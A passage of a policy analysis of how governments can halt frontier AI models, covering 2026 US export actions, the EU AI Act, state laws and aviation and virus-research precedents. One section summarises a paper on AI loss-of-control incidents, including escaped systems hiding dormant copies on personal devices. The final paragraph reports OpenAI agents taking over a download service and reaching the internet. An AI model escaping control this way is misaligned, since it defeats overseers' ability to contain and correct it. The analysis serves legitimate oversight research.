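Six months is close to recent estimates of the real gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

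Other measures suggest the two countries are almost level. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7 percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record.

Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because a small difference in scores can represent months of work. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average in early 2026. That is about 5 percent of GPT-5.2's score of roughly 152, yet Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was only 1.5 points behind Claude Mythos Preview on a public science test where both scored above 90 percent, but it scored 42 percent to Mythos Preview's 80 on an unpublished programming test. The estimates in months are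 more useful for judging the downsides of a pause.

### The November rule on remote chips

Chinese companies had been getting around US limits on chip exports by renting advanced chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for many shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, because of the risk that the chips will end up elsewhere.

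"Significant" means more than the computing power of about 760 H100 chips, counted across linked data centers. A Chinese company that rented slightly less could still reach the upper limit in MIRI's agreement in about a month, so the rule makes the largest training runs harder but is far from a halt. The rule also removes a special export category for model weights that the department had already decided not to enforce. Officials would need another legal power to keep a US developer from sending weights to a foreign partner.

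A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expected longer gaps between its major releases, growing from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If all Chinese developers slowed that much, a leading US developer that waited 90 days would lose about a month and a half of its lead.

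That is a forecast, and Moonshot may not lose all its access. Besides the rule, Chinese developers face a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, to both. It is too early to tell how much each contributed.

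### Whether slowing at home also slows China

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal.

The opposing view is that a pause would give China the lead. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate allows for little slowdown among Chinese developers when American ones pause. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, believes China wants to overtake the United States by 2030, but also calls it a "fast-following adversary" that depends on imitation and theft. If it does, Chinese developers would have less new American work to copy during a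 pause.

Some evidence suggests that copying matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which should give it a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is shorter, and Chinese developers may be making up the difference by copying, though good research of their own could also explain it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip restrictions.

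However, rivals could keep copying after a pause began, spending the first months learning from models that American companies had already released. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of US models they distill. The slowdown that Lifland and colleagues describe would probably come late, so it would reduce the drawbacks of a long pause more than those of a 90-day wait.

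Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A 90-day wait would then use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But rivals who could no longer copy American models would depend on their own chips and research, so they would not slow down when American companies did. A pause of a year or two could still let them catch up.

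On current evidence, a US halt of two or three months looks acceptable, even if rivals copy nothing from American developers. A halt lasting years would need either China's agreement or much stronger evidence that Chinese progress depends on American progress.

### When a system is already out of control

All of this assumes the system is still where its developer put it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sets out what to do when it is not. People would first contain the system, then neutralize it, and only then restore whatever they had shut down. The paper also lists response plans from RAND, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

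The right response depends on whether an AI is deliberately resisting control. Several AI systems might accidentally trigger one another faster than people could follow. The paper recommends automatic circuit breakers for this case, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. A breaker should disconnect the systems if it fails. An AI that resists control calls for a planned series of increasingly strong measures, each approved by more senior officials than the last. Nobody should relax a measure until they have confirmed that the danger is gone.

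The paper divides incidents into three classes. In the mildest, people isolate the system within a single data center, which the developer can often do alone. In the second, authorities shut down groups of data centers, cut network connections or disable robots. In the most severe, they turn off power and industrial production. That would disrupt food, water and medical care for perhaps billions of people, so the paper reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

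Containment by itself may only pause the problem. The system might have hidden dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart when the networks came back. One proposal is to build another AI to hunt it down, but this is hypothetical, and the second AI might need as much freedom as its target. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be more reliable, but according to the paper, probably no one would do this unless the damage had already been close to existential.

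Like a halt order, these plans work only on infrastructure that authorities can find and control, and the paper admits that a sophisticated system may have spread beyond it. To shut down machines in another country, officials would need its cooperation or would have to violate its sovereignty. The paper leaves aside that problem and the question of how anyone would detect the loss of control.

A halt order has the best chance of stopping a capable system that has just escaped, because the system may still depend on a few computers that people can identify. One cloud company might then be able to stop it by closing an account. To act that quickly, officials would need to have agreed beforehand with the major cloud companies, at home and abroad, on whom to call at any hour and what evidence would be enough.

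## How governments have used the powers they have

In June 2026, the US government used an export control law to cut off users' access to two frontier models. This was one of four interventions in about ten weeks, and the only one for which officials cited a specific statute.

| Intervention in 2026 | Legal basis | Stated reason | Duration | What the government published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to wider access to Mythos Preview, by May 1 | None cited | Security, and too little computing power | About a month | Nothing |
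| Executive order on frontier models, June 2 | The president's general authority | Cyber risks from advanced AI | Continuing | The order, but not the framework that followed |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | 18 days | Not the order, which leaked |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | None, because it was a request | Testing rules were unfinished | 12 days | Nothing at the time; OpenAI announced it |

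### The objection to sharing Mythos

In April about 50 organizations had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites a Bloomberg report, based on an anonymous official, that the White House had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan. The concerns included security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

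Anthropic could presumably have gone ahead, since nobody had ordered it not to. But it did not announce an expansion until June 2, when it added about 150 organizations, twice the number the White House had opposed. The security requirements it set for the new organizations may have satisfied officials. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the objection became public only through anonymous remarks.

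### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of that expansion. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials help choose.

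The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the president could not have created a licensing system anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

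Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

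The letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specifics. The company understood that officials were reacting to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, of which it had received only verbal evidence. The two explanations are compatible, because a foreign intelligence service could use such a bypass, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix one bypass in days, but it would have to work indefinitely to keep foreign spies off a public service.

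The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter used a procedure that lets Commerce tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export license. Just Security notes that the department had often done this to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This time the department also relied on a 2018 power over emerging technologies that it had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted.

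Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses. One is that one of the rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including those from US allies.

Second, a person who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access alone did not count. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

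The government could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access gradually transfers those abilities. The concern is reasonable, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. However, the export rules exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not make access an export.

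A user of the models sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to decide whether Commerce had the power to impose them.

The factual case for the order also looks weak on the published evidence. In the Amazon report that led to the order, Fable found software flaws, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same ones. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

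These tests come from the company the order hurt, and the government has not published any tests of its own. But Commerce soon stopped disputing the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the department's testing center, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The models returned in stages. A June 26 letter let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, but officials knew who would be using it. A June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models, and the public regained access to Fable on July 1, with a new filter that also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

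Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for research. These measures may be useful, but Anthropic agreed to them while its main product was offline, when it was not in a good position to refuse. The remedy was also much broader than the problem. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until the repair was ready, so that hundreds of millions of people could keep using the rest of the service. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues more generally that the United States has no standard process for evaluating these risks and no proportionate remedies.

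### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The stated reason was that officials were still building their testing framework.

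OpenAI complied the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had expected to stagger the release, but not to start with about 20 partners and have the government approve each customer. OpenAI itself announced the restriction and objected to it, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

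The request was faster and milder than the order against Anthropic, and no existing customer lost a service. It also gave OpenAI nothing to challenge in court.

### A license in all but name

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, though he acknowledges that no single step does so. OpenAI accepted its limits two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose two models, and Conner sees the export order as an implicit threat to every developer that declines a request. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to courts.

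Conner is right about the pressure. A company that refuses an official request has to guess what will follow, and the events of June showed one possibility. The system still differs from formal licensing, under which a company knows what it must submit and can appeal if it is denied a license. A developer may be freer to refuse than Conner thinks, but it would have to risk serious consequences to find out.

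The finished framework has not clarified the position. The White House completed it on August 1 and showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. If so, the government is asking for containment as well as a delay. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not restrict open models after their release.

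On September 1, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to obtain the framework document and its legal basis (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner still could not say which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Lawfare). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

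Some secrecy is justified. A published cyber test would help developers train models to pass it, and could point attackers to useful techniques. But this doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take, or how a company can appeal. Semafor offers a less sinister explanation, that officials have not yet worked out much of the process. An unfinished process would still be a poor basis for deciding which customers may use a model.

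### What European officials can do

The European Union has the clearest written power to order a model's withdrawal. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, or to take milder measures to reduce a risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, although companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

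Before acting, the Commission can demand documents and test the model, including by accessing its source code. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a danger. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, but the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The Commission can accept a company's promise to fix the problem and make it binding. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

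This protects a company far more than the June 12 letter did, and officials can choose from a range of measures to suit the danger. The Commission has had the power for only four months, so nobody yet knows how quickly it would act. The law also generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

European officials had already interrupted an AI service under an older law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a data breach, the lack of age checks and doubts about the legality of using personal data for training. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The order dealt with privacy rather than catastrophic risk, but the authority published it and, in April, the conditions for lifting it, so the public could see why the service had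 stopped and what OpenAI had to do to restore it. The service returned after about four weeks, once OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

### What state officials can do

Three US states have laws on frontier models, and none gives officials the power to stop a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek fines, but the shutdown power in Newsom's November recommendations would need a new law.

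New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 went further by forbidding developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that rule in amendments agreed with the governor.

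The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own safety plan, but Illinois officials could then respond only with fines and publicity.

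These laws could still help someone else order a halt. In June, the Commerce Department acted on one company's report about another's product. Incident reports and audits would give officials evidence they could compare across developers, if the states passed it on quickly enough.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

For decades, aviation officials have had the power to ground dangerous planes, but they have to decide when to use it. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data led an automated system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

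That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years, if nobody fixed the problem. A congressional investigation made the estimate public a year later. On March 10, 2019, a second plane crashed, this time in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12. That evening, the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It ordered the grounding on March 13, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two crashes. The order remained in effect until November 18, 2020, when the FAA approved new software and required changes to pilot training and maintenance.

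The FAA had enough authority to ground the plane after the first crash, but it waited four and a half months because it expected the instructions to pilots to be enough until the repair was ready. It delayed despite having a numerical estimate of the danger, good data and a century of experience with aircraft. AI regulators lack comparable estimates, data and experience. Even with clear authority to halt AI development, officials could also wait too long if they trusted a developer's temporary fix too much.

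### The pause on virus research

The US government was quicker to stop some research on viruses, although no member of the public had been harmed. On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people. Scientists had argued about such work since 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A series of accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, prompted the pause. None of the accidents involved the kind of experiments that the government paused.

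The White House could act quickly because the government was withholding its own money. It had no similar power over privately funded research, and it only asked researchers who already had federal grants to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health identified 21 affected projects and later let 10 of them continue as exceptions. This suggests that the pause was too broad at first, but that officials could narrow it without ending it.

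The pause ended on December 19, 2017, when the government adopted a process for reviewing such studies one by one. Officials had needed more than three years to design a process for a small number of projects. Sanders and Casar propose pausing advanced AI until a new department is ready, and that pause could easily last longer than they expect. The new review process was also not very open. In 2019, the journal Science revealed that the reviewers had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it.

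### Speed, openness and error

Officials can evidently stop a product within days once they decide to. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, and the FAA three days after the second crash. How long the halts lasted varied much more, depending largely on what had to happen before they could end. Anthropic trained a new filter in under three weeks, Boeing's repairs and their approval took 20 months, and the review process for virus research took 38 months. A law that lets officials halt a model should therefore require them to say at the outset what would end the halt. They should name a specific repair that everyone can work on, because a model can stay offline for years if officials only promise to write better rules.

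The US government's record on openness is poor. In 2026 the public learned most of what it knows from the companies, leaked letters and anonymous officials. Openness matters for safety as well as fairness. When the FAA lifted the grounding order, every airline could read which repairs it required. Other AI developers had no official account of what had been wrong with Fable, so they had to rely on Anthropic's description to check their own models for the same weakness.

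The FAA waited too long to act, while the order against Anthropic appears to have been much broader than the danger justified. Two cases are too few to estimate how often governments err in either direction, but if governments published their reasons, outsiders could at least compare each decision with what happened next.

The request to OpenAI had a different weakness, because officials were controlling customers' access while the problem was inside the company. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26, as OpenAI's agents were starting to take over the company's download service. The administration cleared the model for broad release on July 8, the day the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI itself missed this, so officials reviewing a product launch could hardly have known, and their decision may still have been right for the filtered public version. The framework's reported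 limits on employees' access might catch more such problems in future, but only for models that a company plans to release.
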